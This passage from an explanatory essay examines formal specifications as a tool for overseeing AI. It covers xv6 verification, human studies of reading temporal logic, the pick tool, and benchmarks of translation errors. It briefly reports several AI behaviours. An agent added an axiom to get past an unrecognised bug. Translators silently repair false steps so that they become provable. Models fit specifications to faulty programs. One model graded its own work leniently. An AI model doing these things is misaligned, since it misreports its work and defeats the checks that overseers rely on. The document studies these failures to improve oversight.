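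But a theorem about real hardware needs a description of that hardware. *Islaris* (Sammler, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the lengths of two official descriptions, 14,000 lines for RISC-V and 113,000 for Arm. In the Arm description, the instruction that adds 64 to a register takes 146 lines, while some hand-written models define it in one. Loading a single byte involves more than 2,000 lines. For xv6, the chip description makes up 82% of everything the theorem depends on.

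Even a description that long isn't complete. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells over and over until bits flip in neighbouring cells. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe the electronics of the memory chip. Making the specification more realistic also makes it longer, and Dougherty and a co-author warned that reviewing it can become as hard as reviewing the code.

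Engineers can sometimes keep a specification short by leaving details open. If they prove that a program works however the compiler rounds decimal numbers, they get a stronger result and don't have to describe the rounding. This doesn't work when the guarantee depends on the detail. For example, they can't prove a reactor controller safe for every way the temperature might respond to it, so they have to describe how the temperature responds.

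The length of a requirement is a poor guide to the length of its full specification. Dodds (2024), in *Proofs in the Wild*, compares two one-line requirements. Engineers can define the first, "Data should not flow from high to low security domains", for an operating system by labelling data and describing what each operation does with the labels. The second, for an AI that designs chemicals, is "Do not generate chemicals that harm humans". Defining it would require models of chemistry and human biology, an account of what the law and social convention count as harm, and some way to cover harmless chemicals that become dangerous in combination.

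However, someone who reviews the xv6 code instead of the theorem also has to know how the processor behaves, and usually relies on memory or a manual. Formalization makes people write down how the environment behaves, which they already depended on, so it would be unfair to count the 21,212 lines against the theorem and nothing against the code.

### Translating whole theories

Min and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on the easy part of translation. Most work in the field translates one statement at a time into a language whose definitions already exist. The best method they report gets 71.4% of such statements right in the Euclid system, where people had written all the layers beneath them. They knew of no method that tried to write those layers. Agents have since begun to write them. Claude wrote the intermediate statements in its proof of Fermat's theorem, and agents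 wrote tens of thousands of lines of specifications for xv6.

Some of their examples are more about the work of formalizing than the work of checking. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Formalizing it took 11 years, but most of that work went into the proof, which a reader of the statement can ignore. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project in a much newer area of mathematics, is a better example because its team had to formalize large parts of the theory before they could state the theorem.

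Law is closer to what a translate-then-execute system might face in practice. HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, comes with hundreds of pages of regulations. Min and colleagues show a fragment of it in Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. The fragment combines three clauses, which cover patients' access to their own records, people who act for a patient, and minors. Whether a parent may see a teenager's records depends on all three, so nobody can check the translation of one clause without the others. When they wrote, nobody had fully formalized any large body of policy like this.

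Answering the parent's question may take only a few steps of deduction once the rules are formalized. The solver saves little work, but the specification has to include every exception in the regulations that could apply.

### Why a wider proof can leave less to read

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that verifying more of a system can reduce what people have to read.

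A program's specification may fit on a page, but the definition of its programming language can fill a book, and two teams may understand that definition differently. For example, C forbids reading the 101st item in a list of 100 and doesn't define what happens if a program does it. Suppose the programmers believe that such a read returns a harmless default value, while the compiler team assumes that it never happens. The compiler may then delete safety checks that the program relies on, even though both teams could have valid proofs, each based on its own understanding of the language.

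Chlipala proposes proving everything in one system, against one shared definition. Let B be the description of the lowest layer, L the definition of the programming language and T the guarantee that users want. One proof establishes B → L, meaning that the compiler and hardware run programs as L describes. Another establishes L → T. Together they give B → T, which does not contain L.

The first proof fails if L specifies behavior the hardware doesn't have, and the second fails if L specifies too little. If both proofs succeed despite a mistake in L, the mistake can't affect T, although it could affect other properties that T doesn't cover. People therefore have to read only T and B.

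Chlipala helped build a small example, a lightbulb controlled over the internet. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) proved the lightbulb's application, drivers, compiler and processor correct as a single object.

xv6 is larger, and the mechanism worked there too. The project contains 85,030 lines of specifications for the kernel's internal parts, and the final theorem depends on none of them. In one case, two parts of the kernel both wrote to the console's serial port. Each had a valid proof of its own, but the proofs wouldn't fit together, because each assumed sole control of the port. The conflict was a real bug that could have overflowed the port's buffer.

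How much reading this saves depends on where the proof stops. The table uses the actual size of the RISC-V description, 14,000 lines. The other sizes are invented: 100 lines for the guarantee, 5,000 for the programming language and 500 for the language that describes circuits.

| The proof covers | A reader must trust | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| The program | The guarantee and the programming language | 5,100 |
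| The program and compiler | The guarantee and the processor's instructions | 14,100 |
| The program, compiler and processor | The guarantee and the circuit language | 600 |

Extending the proof to the compiler adds to the reading, but a further extension makes the reading much shorter. A wider proof shortens the reading only when the new bottom layer has a shorter description than the old one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's total is so large because they stopped at the processor.

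The proofs don't protect against a mistake in the top or bottom layer. For a time, xv6's theorem about surviving power failures was vacuous. It assumed the machine restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so a crash could never damage anything. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read all of it, and found out only when they asked the agents whether every project was finished. Another time, an agent changed the xv6 code and added an axiom to get around a bug it hadn't recognized.

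A typical translate-then-execute system also has less to cancel. The lab's rules, its facts and the question all belong to the outer statement, with no inner layer between them and the answer. Chlipala's argument applies to engineered systems with many layers, but hardly to a policy or a word problem.

### Sharing the reading

Shared definitions can help with both. If N projects use the same chip description and split the work of checking it, each one's share of the reading for a theorem like xv6's is

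4,627 + 21,212 ÷ N lines.

A project on its own has 25,839 lines to check. With ten projects, each project's share falls to about 6,750 lines, roughly the size of the xv6 kernel, and with a hundred it falls to about 4,840.

RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, has adopted this description as its official specification, so many people have reason to check it. It still contained an error that, under certain conditions, let one processor core bring back a memory mapping that another had just deleted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the error when they couldn't complete part of their proof, and the description's developers agreed that it was a real fault.

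They also tested their model of the whole machine, which saves some of the reading. They ran short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, then proved that the model could produce every result they observed. These tests can't cover every case, but they check the model against observed behavior rather than another formal text.

Mathlib lets mathematicians share definitions in the same way. Within a single program, engineers can use a class invariant, a property that every operation on a certain kind of object must preserve. If an account balance must never fall below zero, a reviewer can check that rule once instead of looking for it in every function's specification, which is the reduction in work Lahiri hopes for. A stored company policy can also be checked once and reused, but if a system creates new definitions for every question, reviewers have to check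 them each time.

### Which specifications stay short

Specifications stay short when a few rules have consequences that take a long time to work out. In a meeting-planning problem, each extra friend adds a few lines about where and when that person is free. The number of possible orders in which to meet them grows much faster, from 120 with five friends to more than 3.6 million with ten. In much of mathematics, problems that take a long time to solve can also be stated briefly once a trusted library supplies the definitions.

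A compiler can also grow without lengthening its outer specification. Engineers can add optimizations to CompCert, for example, while the definition of C stays the same. An operating system's specification grows with its code, because every new service for users needs its own description. The specification can still be simpler than the code, as it is for seL4.

For payrolls, company policies and laws, the specification grows with the rulebook, and most questions need only a few steps of deduction. The length problem is worse for requirements about harm in the physical world, whose definitions may be far longer than the program they govern. A formal version of HIPAA would probably be at least as long as the rules it translates, but it could still be worth having because one careful review would serve every patient.

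## Whether people can tell what a specification says

One careful review of a formal law can serve every patient only if the reviewer can tell whether the translation is faithful. Researchers often assume that reviewers can. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, interpretable to humans. None of the 25 papers they found had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors, so they ran a test themselves.

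### Judging rules for a robot

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to judge rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who stood still. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, in which G[0,30] means "at every step from 0 to 30" and F[0,30] means "at some step from 0 to 30".

Participants first worked through practice questions with feedback. Each then saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of rules, and chose one of three answers:

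- every plan that obeys the rules wins
- no plan can obey the rules
- some plan that obeys the rules loses.

Participants earned extra money for each correct answer, but their average score was only 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

People leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss, and both results were statistically significant. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

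Participants saw some rules as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the layout made no significant difference to how well they judged the rules, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main explanation.

Knowing formal methods helped participants a little. The 13 who knew them were very confident, but no less confident when they were wrong, so a supervisor can't tell from an expert's confidence whether the expert has understood a specification.

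Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to help people by having them work through examples. Their 55 participants judged rules for a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each answer was either valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%.

A control group only had to say whether a specification was valid. The other two groups had to draw routes that obeyed the rules before answering. They needed three winning routes to call a specification valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, software checked that each route obeyed the rules.

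| Group | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in score were not significant. A made-up rule shows how someone can draw good examples and still give the wrong answer:

G[0,40](more than one square from every red player) ∧ F[0,40](at the goal)

A robot that reaches the goal at step 35 obeys this rule but loses. Someone checking the rule can easily miss this by drawing three quick, safe routes that obey it and win. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved an invalid specification had usually drawn routes that did obey it. They understood what the rules required but overlooked the other routes the rules allowed. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

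### Readers who know the notation

Most of the participants in these experiments were new to formal logic, but Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who had experience with it. Two of the researchers had attended a research talk that began with a short introduction to linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the robots' language. The introduction contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it.

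They then tested students on a university logic course and researchers who already knew the notation.

| Group | Errors when putting a formula into English | Errors when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

This is fairly encouraging for translate-then-execute systems, because the person only has to read the specification. But many readers made the same few mistakes. "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on at some point, yet half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 students tested in 2022 treated that as optional at least once. Several people, including four of the researchers, also misread a formula meaning "if the light is red now, it will be red three steps from now". They thought it applied whenever the light is red, but without an "always" in front, it applies only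 to the first moment.

Siu and colleagues summarize older studies of Z, a notation for specifying software, in which Vinter and colleagues found that trained computer scientists often applied habits from ordinary language. They treated a case as relevant because its words matched the words in a rule, and when the symbols stood for real things, they reasoned from what they knew about those things. The reversed lab rule, Trained(x) → MayEnter(x), makes both mistakes easy because it uses the same two terms as the correct rule, and trained people usually can enter real labs.

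In another study of Z, students recognized symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations correctly 63% of the time. The lab rule is an implication, so a reader can know every symbol in it and still misread it.

### The cost of approving too easily

A reviewer who makes mistakes can still be useful to a supervisor if the mistakes are mostly false alarms. Suppose a model translates 1,000 rules and gets 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers check every translation. The first approves 90% of the faithful translations and catches 40% of the unfaithful ones. The second approves 40% of the faithful translations and catches 90% of the unfaithful ones. Both would score 65% in an experiment with equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful translations.

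| | Lenient reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful translations approved | 810 | 360 |
| Faithful translations sent back | 90 | 540 |
| Unfaithful translations sent back | 40 | 90 |
| Unfaithful translations approved | 60 | 10 |
| Share of approved translations that are wrong | 6.9% | 2.7% |

The suspicious reviewer creates a lot of extra work, because someone has to recheck 540 good translations. But the lenient reviewer lets 60 wrong rules through to the solver, which will produce valid derivations from them, and nobody has a reason to look at those rules again. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an overseer, because a reviewer who approved everything would judge 90% of these translations correctly and catch no errors.

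The evidence suggests that people generally lean towards approval, but it is mixed. Siu and colleagues reanalysed part of the data from a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which people judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. Readers again had more trouble when the correct answer was "no". The studies of Z found a similar bias. However, Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. Their study had fewer participants, each of whom judged only ten specifications, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

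### How far these results carry

The robot tasks require more than checking a translation. To compare MayEnter(x) → Trained(x) with "Staff may enter only if they have been trained", a reader has to understand both statements but doesn't have to predict everything that could happen in the lab. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that their task was especially demanding because participants had to foresee every consequence of the rules. Greenman and colleagues' reading task is closer to checking a translation, and their participants got 76% to 85% of it right.

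So the 45% and 65% figures probably underestimate how well people would check a short translated rule. They are more relevant to someone deciding whether a policy is safe to use, because that person has to predict its consequences. Even then, the figures come mostly from beginners in a single session.

Length doesn't explain the low scores. The first robot experiment used specifications of 17 to 49 symbols and the second used 43 to 97, and complexity had no significant effect in either. People misjudged even these short specifications, although the case for translation relies on specifications being short. The earlier step-count model assumed that a reviewer who reads six formal statements will correct half of the errors in them, but Siu and colleagues' participants noticed less than half the time when a specification allowed the robots to lose.

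Whether translation helps oversight also depends on how well the same people could check free-form reasoning. No published experiment appears to have compared the two by giving one group a specification with a solver's answer and another group the model's prose, with the same misreadings of the same problems in both.

The closest study uses school maths. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people worked solutions, most with a planted error, and asked them to find the faulty step. Each person saw the solutions in one of four formats.

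| Format | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive prose | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive program-like steps | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

Program-like steps beat ordinary prose by 9 points, but they came with colours, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the solution. Prose with those features did nearly as well, so the program-like format itself added about 2 points at most. Readers also had just as many steps to check, because the format showed the whole calculation instead of leaving any steps to a solver.

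A second study gives a reason not to rely on what people say they find clear. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) presented reasoning to 50 people in six formats, none of them formal. Participants preferred the formats that split a problem into a plan or a series of subproblems, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step prose. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred.

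### Showing people situations

If people struggle to read formulas, an alternative is to show them situations and ask which ones the rule should allow. Siu and colleagues similarly suggested letting users choose between several specifications and showing them examples of what each one permits.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, a paper for the 2026 programming conference ECOOP, built a tool called pick that does both. It works as follows:

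1. The user describes a rule in ordinary language.
2. One or more language models write several candidate specifications, usually about four.
3. The tool computes situations that some candidates allow and others forbid, and shows the user two at a time.
4. The user accepts or rejects each situation, or answers "unsure", which doesn't count.
5. If the user accepts a situation, every candidate that allows it gets a vote in favour, and every candidate that forbids it gets a vote against. If the user rejects it, the candidates that allow it get a vote against, and the others get nothing.
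6. The tool drops any candidate with two votes against, then looks for situations that separate the rest. It stops when one candidate with at least one vote in favour is left, or when none is.

When the user rejects a situation, no candidate specification gets a vote in favour, so a specification can't win just because the user disliked the alternatives. A candidate is dropped only after two votes against it, so a single mistake by the user won't usually remove the right one.

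Suppose the candidates are the four lab specifications compared earlier. The tool shows a manager the two situations where they differ, and the manager accepts one situation and rejects the other.

| Candidate | Trained person turned away (accepted) | Untrained person let in (rejected) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MayEnter → Trained | For | No vote | Kept |
| Trained → MayEnter | Against | Against | Dropped |
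| MayEnter ↔ Trained | Against | No vote | Dropped |
| Always true | For | Against | Dropped |

Only one situation separates each of the last two wrong formulas from the correct one. The tool therefore lowers its limit to one vote against and drops both, leaving the correct formula.

The situations have to include what happened. If the tool asked "Bo has been trained, so may he enter?", the manager could only answer "unsure", because the rule doesn't settle the answer. If the manager thinks every trained person should get in, their answers will lead to a different formula from the one the text supports. Because the answers reflect what the user wants, the tool can expose a badly written rule as well as a bad translation.

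### How well it works

Prasad and colleagues tested the tool with three groups of 50 paid online participants. Some problems involved regular expressions, patterns that tell a program which strings of text to accept. Others involved access policies much like the lab rule. One group chose directly from a list of candidates. The other two judged situations, one with the candidates visible and the other with them hidden. The table gives the percentage who reached the right result.

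| Problem | Chose from a list | Judged situations, candidates visible | Judged situations, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: strings of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Pattern: times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Pattern: dates (no candidate correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Pattern: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting files | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy: grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
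| Policy: servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People scored higher every time when they judged situations, though the gains were not significant for variable names or for servers and firewalls. Seeing the candidates made no significant difference. None of the 13 people in the list group who regularly used regular expressions solved both the first problem and the dates problem.

The dates problem is the most relevant to oversight because every candidate was wrong, so the right response was to reject them all. Only 26% of the people choosing from a list did so, compared with about two thirds of those who used the tool to judge situations. Part of this gain may come from a general tendency to reject candidates. On the access policies, people using the tool were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate every candidate even though one was correct. That mistake means another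 attempt is needed. People choosing from a list were more likely to end up with a policy that looked right but was subtly wrong.

Hurley and colleagues also used examples, but their participants had to invent them, and people who think a rule is correct tend to invent examples that fit it. Pick selects examples on which the candidates disagree, so users see these cases even if they would not have thought of them.

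Volunteers also used the tool on linear temporal logic, without needing to know the notation. They reached the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. The comparison is biased in the tool's favor, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the tool already had the correct one among its candidates.

The method also helps with long specifications. Each situation is still one person asking to do one thing to one file, however long the access policy is. The number of judgements also stayed manageable. In the temporal-logic study, people who got the right answer needed a median of 8 judgements with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine.

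But if all the tool's candidates leave out the same exception, none of the disagreements between them will reveal it. The tool can still show situations that the last candidate allows or forbids, but it can't identify which ones matter. It also needs a formal language in which a program can compute the difference between two specifications and find an example of it. This rules out general database queries, whose results can be hard for people to judge anyway. Even with the tool, about a third of participants got a typical problem wrong. They didn't know the policies and were paid about $5, so a manager checking a real rule might do better.

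### Clearer notation and guided questions

A better notation may help people who have to read formulas. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, compared ordinary temporal logic with a version arranged in levels. One task was to place a circle, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart. The ordinary version puts every movement and ordering constraint into one long formula. The version with levels defines three smaller tasks and gives their order in a single line at the top.

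Participants saw a formula and chose which of four sentences it matched. They were right 65.0% of the time with ordinary formulas and 86.3% with levels, and their average time fell from 78.3 to 47.1 seconds. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to checking a translation. However, Luo and Liu recruited only 25 people and left out five with low scores, which probably raised both percentages. The paired formulas were also not exactly equivalent, so some of the gain may come from simpler content. Still, 65.0% is low for students and graduates in science and engineering, especially after the lowest scorers had been removed.

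*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns model-written code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, to keep the description from leaving out what the code does. A language model compares the description with the user's request, highlights lines that may not match, and asks the user a question about each. The system then repairs the code based on the answers.

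The share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the set of problems. But most of the "users" were language models that could see a correct program. The study with real people had only eight participants, who each used the system on two tasks. Real users may also tire of the questions. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about 9 questions per task on general programming problems and 86 on long financial ones. However, more than half of the questions led to a change in the code.

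Putting the code into English probably didn't produce this gain by itself, since English text didn't help Siu and colleagues' participants. Directing the user's attention seems to matter more. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step that links each part of the request to the matching lines of the description, GPT-5.4's pass rate on a harder set of problems fell from 91.9% to 72.3%. Directing attention this way also means the user depends on a model to detect possible mismatches and won't get a question about any it misses.

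## How often translations are wrong and which automatic checks notice

The more wrong translations reach reviewers, the more it matters that reviewers misread formulas. Recent studies report translation error rates from about 2% to more than 75%. The rates vary this much mainly because researchers gave the models very different things to translate and defined "wrong" differently.

### Error rates

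*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutoring system that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean one step at a time, so each translation is a single claim. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger task, in which AI agents turn 581 programming contest problems into specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Each specification must state which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct.

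*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. An agent received a report and the project's code, and had to specify what the repaired functions should do. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a written requirement and a C program. In 903 cases the program was faulty and the models weren't told.

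| Task | Who translated | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof steps | The tutoring system | Experts judged that the meaning had changed | 1.7% |
| Incorrect proof steps | The tutoring system | The same | 18.8% |
| Contest problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Failing any test | 22.2% |
| Contest problems | GPT-5.3-Codex | The same | 42.2% |
| Contest problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 48.9% |
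| Contest problems | Three open models | The same | 74.5–78.5% |
| CLEVER problems | People | AI agents found an error and CLEVER's authors agreed | 49.7% |
| CLEVER problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent later found a fault in its own specification or ran out of time | 8.7% |
| Bug reports | Claude Opus 4.8 | Model auditors rejected it on any of five criteria | 38.6–54.0% |
| Requirements beside faulty programs | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not parsing, not matching the requirement, or defying classification | 74.0–75.8% |

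These models are no longer the newest, and their successors probably make fewer mistakes.

Length explains part of the spread in error rates, because a low error rate per step can still produce a high error rate per problem. The students' proofs had about eight steps each. If a translator gets 1.7% of correct steps wrong, and the errors are independent, it will translate an eight-step proof without error about 87% of the time (0.983⁸), and a fifty-step proof about 42% of the time.

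The definition of an error matters at least as much. This is clearest in the CLEVER rows, where Claude Opus 4.6's specifications look excellent or poor depending on who judges them. The model judged 147 of its 161 specifications to be acceptable readings of the problem. CLEVER requires a machine-checked proof that a specification is equivalent to the human-written one, and only 59 passed, largely because many of the human-written ones were wrong. The true count is probably closer to 147, but the model was the more lenient judge because it was assessing its own work.

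Bug reports are also hard to specify completely. Ma and colleagues' auditors found that most specifications were right about the functions they described. But on average 42.5% did not cover all the behaviour the report called for. A repair often involves several functions, and the model would specify some correctly and leave out the rest.

Sometimes the text isn't enough to specify what the developers eventually wanted. One report about the scikit-learn library proposed capping certain thresholds at 1, but the official fix starts the list of thresholds with infinity. A specification that follows the report's proposal would fail the project's tests.

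The 75% in the last row needs the most caution. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, and many of the specifications didn't parse. Another 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex to classify automatically. GPT-5.5's success rate would be 26% if all 303 were wrong and 60% if all were right.

The finished SWE-PROOF collection has a far lower error rate than any of these. Auditors compared 3,002 specifications with their bug reports and found no disagreements. But the researchers had sent every specification that failed an earlier check back for revision, so this result measures how well repeated checking works when the official fix is available as a guide, and gives very little information about how often first drafts are wrong.

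### Silent repair

The first two rows of the table are the most important comparison for oversight. Guo and colleagues' system mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so it was about eleven times as likely to change the meaning of a step that contained a mistake. Its overall error rate was only 3.5%, but someone who uses such a system to find mistakes needs accurate translations of the incorrect steps, and the Lean translation changed the student's meaning in almost one in five of those.

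In 12 cases, a compiler error prompted the change. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't fit. Lean rejects the product before any proof begins, and the system sends the error message back to the language model for another attempt. The model can then get a statement that compiles by restoring the transpose, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. If the repaired statement is true, Lean can prove it, and the student may never hear about the mistake.

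This is silent repair, in which the translator turns a false statement into a true one. It does little harm if the user only wants a correct theorem, but it defeats the purpose if the user wants to know whether an AI's reasoning was sound, because the translator removes the errors that the proof checker was supposed to find.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured silent repair on a larger scale in *FaithformBench*. They collected 12,784 steps from maths solutions that people had marked as error-free, and had a language model alter each step slightly to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean. An automatic prover then tried to prove each translation and its negation. If it proved the translation of an invalid step, the translator had almost certainly changed the claim.

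One step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version contained 51 where the original had 45. A translator called Kimina correctly made x a real number when translating the original, but made it a whole number when translating the altered version. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption. Lean would therefore accept a proof of the false claim, even though the translation still contained 51.

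Four of the systems were small models trained specifically to translate mathematics, and all four often repaired errors. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, generally repaired the most. Cornish and colleagues suspect that these models repair errors because developers train them to produce Lean that a prover can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repaired errors much less often.

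A single overall score can hide the problem. Cornish and colleagues combine three rates into a lower bound on how often a translator is unfaithful:

½ × (correct steps whose translation the prover refutes) + ½ × (altered steps whose translation it proves) + (all steps with no usable translation).

Suppose one translator has rates of 2%, 40% and 5%, and another has 10%, 10% and 20%. The first scores 26% and the second 30%, so the first looks better, although it hides four times as many mistakes. Similarly, in the experiment, Goedel had the best overall score of the four specialized systems despite its tendency to repair errors.

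Wang and colleagues found the reverse failure, in which the requirement is right and the model changes it to match a faulty program. The three models in their study wrote 185 specifications that let a faulty program pass verification. According to an automatic classification, 74 were too weak and 111 described what the program did instead of what it was required to do. The classification agreed only moderately with human judgements, so the exact split is uncertain. In both kinds of failure, the solver finds no conflict because the translator has already removed it.

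### What each check catches

The extreme value theorem is a good test case for automatic checks. By this theorem, a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a highest value on that interval. The table compares three invented Lean versions of the theorem's conclusion. All three assume that a ≤ b and that f is continuous on the closed interval from a to b, written `Set.Icc a b` in Lean.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
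|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | `∃ c ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, f x ≤ f c` | `∀ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∃ c ∈ Set.Icc a b, f x ≤ f c` | `∃ M, ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, f x ≤ M` |
| In words | Some point is at least as high as every point | For every point, some point is at least as high | Some number is at least as large as every value |
| Compiles? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provable? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the negation provable? | No | No | No |
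| Provably equivalent to version 1? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False for a function with no highest value? | Yes | No | No |

Only version 1 is faithful. Version 2 swaps "for every" and "there is", which makes it trivial, because any point is at least as high as itself. Version 3 is a nontrivial but weaker theorem. It guarantees that the function's values stay below some limit, but not that the function reaches a highest value.

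Compiling shows only that a statement is well-formed. Of the 245 faulty specifications that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote for contest problems, 54 didn't compile, so a compiler would have caught about 22% of them. A system that keeps retrying until something compiles can also create errors, as the missing transpose shows.

Proving a formal statement or its negation shows whether that statement is true, but this tests the translation only if someone already knows whether the original is true. Cornish and colleagues knew because they had altered the steps themselves. In ordinary use, a proof of the negation could mean that either the reasoning or the translation was wrong. The check also compares only truth values, so a translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would pass. Sometimes the prover can prove neither the statement nor its negation, so its truth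 remains unknown.

Translating the specification back into words can expose every error in the table, if the translation is literal and someone compares it carefully with the original. But a model may recognize a famous theorem and write down its correct statement instead of translating the specification as written. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the model that does the back-translation only the Lean code and any error message, not the student's proof.

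Students who couldn't write Lean proofs read these descriptions and judged whether the system had translated their steps correctly. They agreed with experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. That is much better than people did when judging rules for robots, but the task was easier, since each description covered one small step and the students knew what they had meant. The study also included only 40 unfaithful steps.

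Agreement between translations doesn't always show that they mean the same thing, because any two provable theorems count as equivalent. In the extreme value example, a prover can show that all three versions are equivalent by proving each one separately. The check is more useful for rules and program specifications, which are true in some cases and false in others, as with the lab rule and its reversal.

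Even there, the check depends on a reliable reference. Sosso and colleagues found 80 flawed specifications among CLEVER's 161 references, and 13 more problems that allowed a reasonable reading different from the reference. They had Claude write up to four readings of each of 105 problems, and only 15 of the 290 specifications matched the reference. A specification that no program could satisfy also counts as equivalent to a reference with the same flaw.

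Tests of accepted and rejected behaviour caught both wrong versions in the table. The test used a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals x everywhere except at 1, where it drops to 0. Its values get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so it has no highest value. The theorem doesn't apply to this function, because it isn't continuous, but the theorem's conclusion should be false for it. The conclusion is false in version 1 but true in both wrong versions.

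Agarwal and colleagues had an unusually good supply of such tests. Participants in the contests can look for inputs that make each other's programs fail, and the researchers turned these attacks into tests. In one problem, a program must pair up numbers so that the numbers in each pair share no divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that they weren't both even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6, which a participant's faulty program had produced.

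Tests of correct behaviour alone would have missed this. 76.6% of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed those tests, but only 57.8% also rejected everything they should. A finite set of tests can't cover every case, and someone has to supply the right answers. Contest problems come with those answers, but for a new problem the user may have to judge concrete situations, as in the previous section.

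Adversarial auditors look for the cases that tests leave out. In one of Ma and colleagues' checks, a language model tries to write a program that satisfies the specification but that anyone who had read the bug report would call wrong. The verifier then checks whether the program does satisfy the specification. A successful attack produces a program that people can inspect themselves instead of trusting the auditor. If no attack succeeds, that shows only that these auditors found nothing in the time they had.

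Judging whether a specification covers everything in the report depends more on the auditor's own reading. Ma and colleagues had a stronger model repeat that part of the audit, and its three votes agreed closely, but copies of one model could easily share a misreading. Better evidence for the verdicts is that they correlated with test results the auditors never saw. When an agent wrote both a specification and a repair, the specification failed the audit 92.3% of the time if the repair failed the project's tests, and 50.5% of the time if the repair passed them.

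Some specifications assume what someone was supposed to prove. Suppose a bug report says that a function returns the wrong total. If the specification includes an axiom saying that the function returns the right total, everything built on it verifies, but the bug remains. Ma and colleagues therefore allow axioms only about functions that the repair doesn't change, and they run the real functions to check whether the axioms hold. Similarly, the tutoring system once mistook a student's incorrect claim for a restatement of a known fact and accepted it, because the system doesn't check known facts.

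### Why checks fail together

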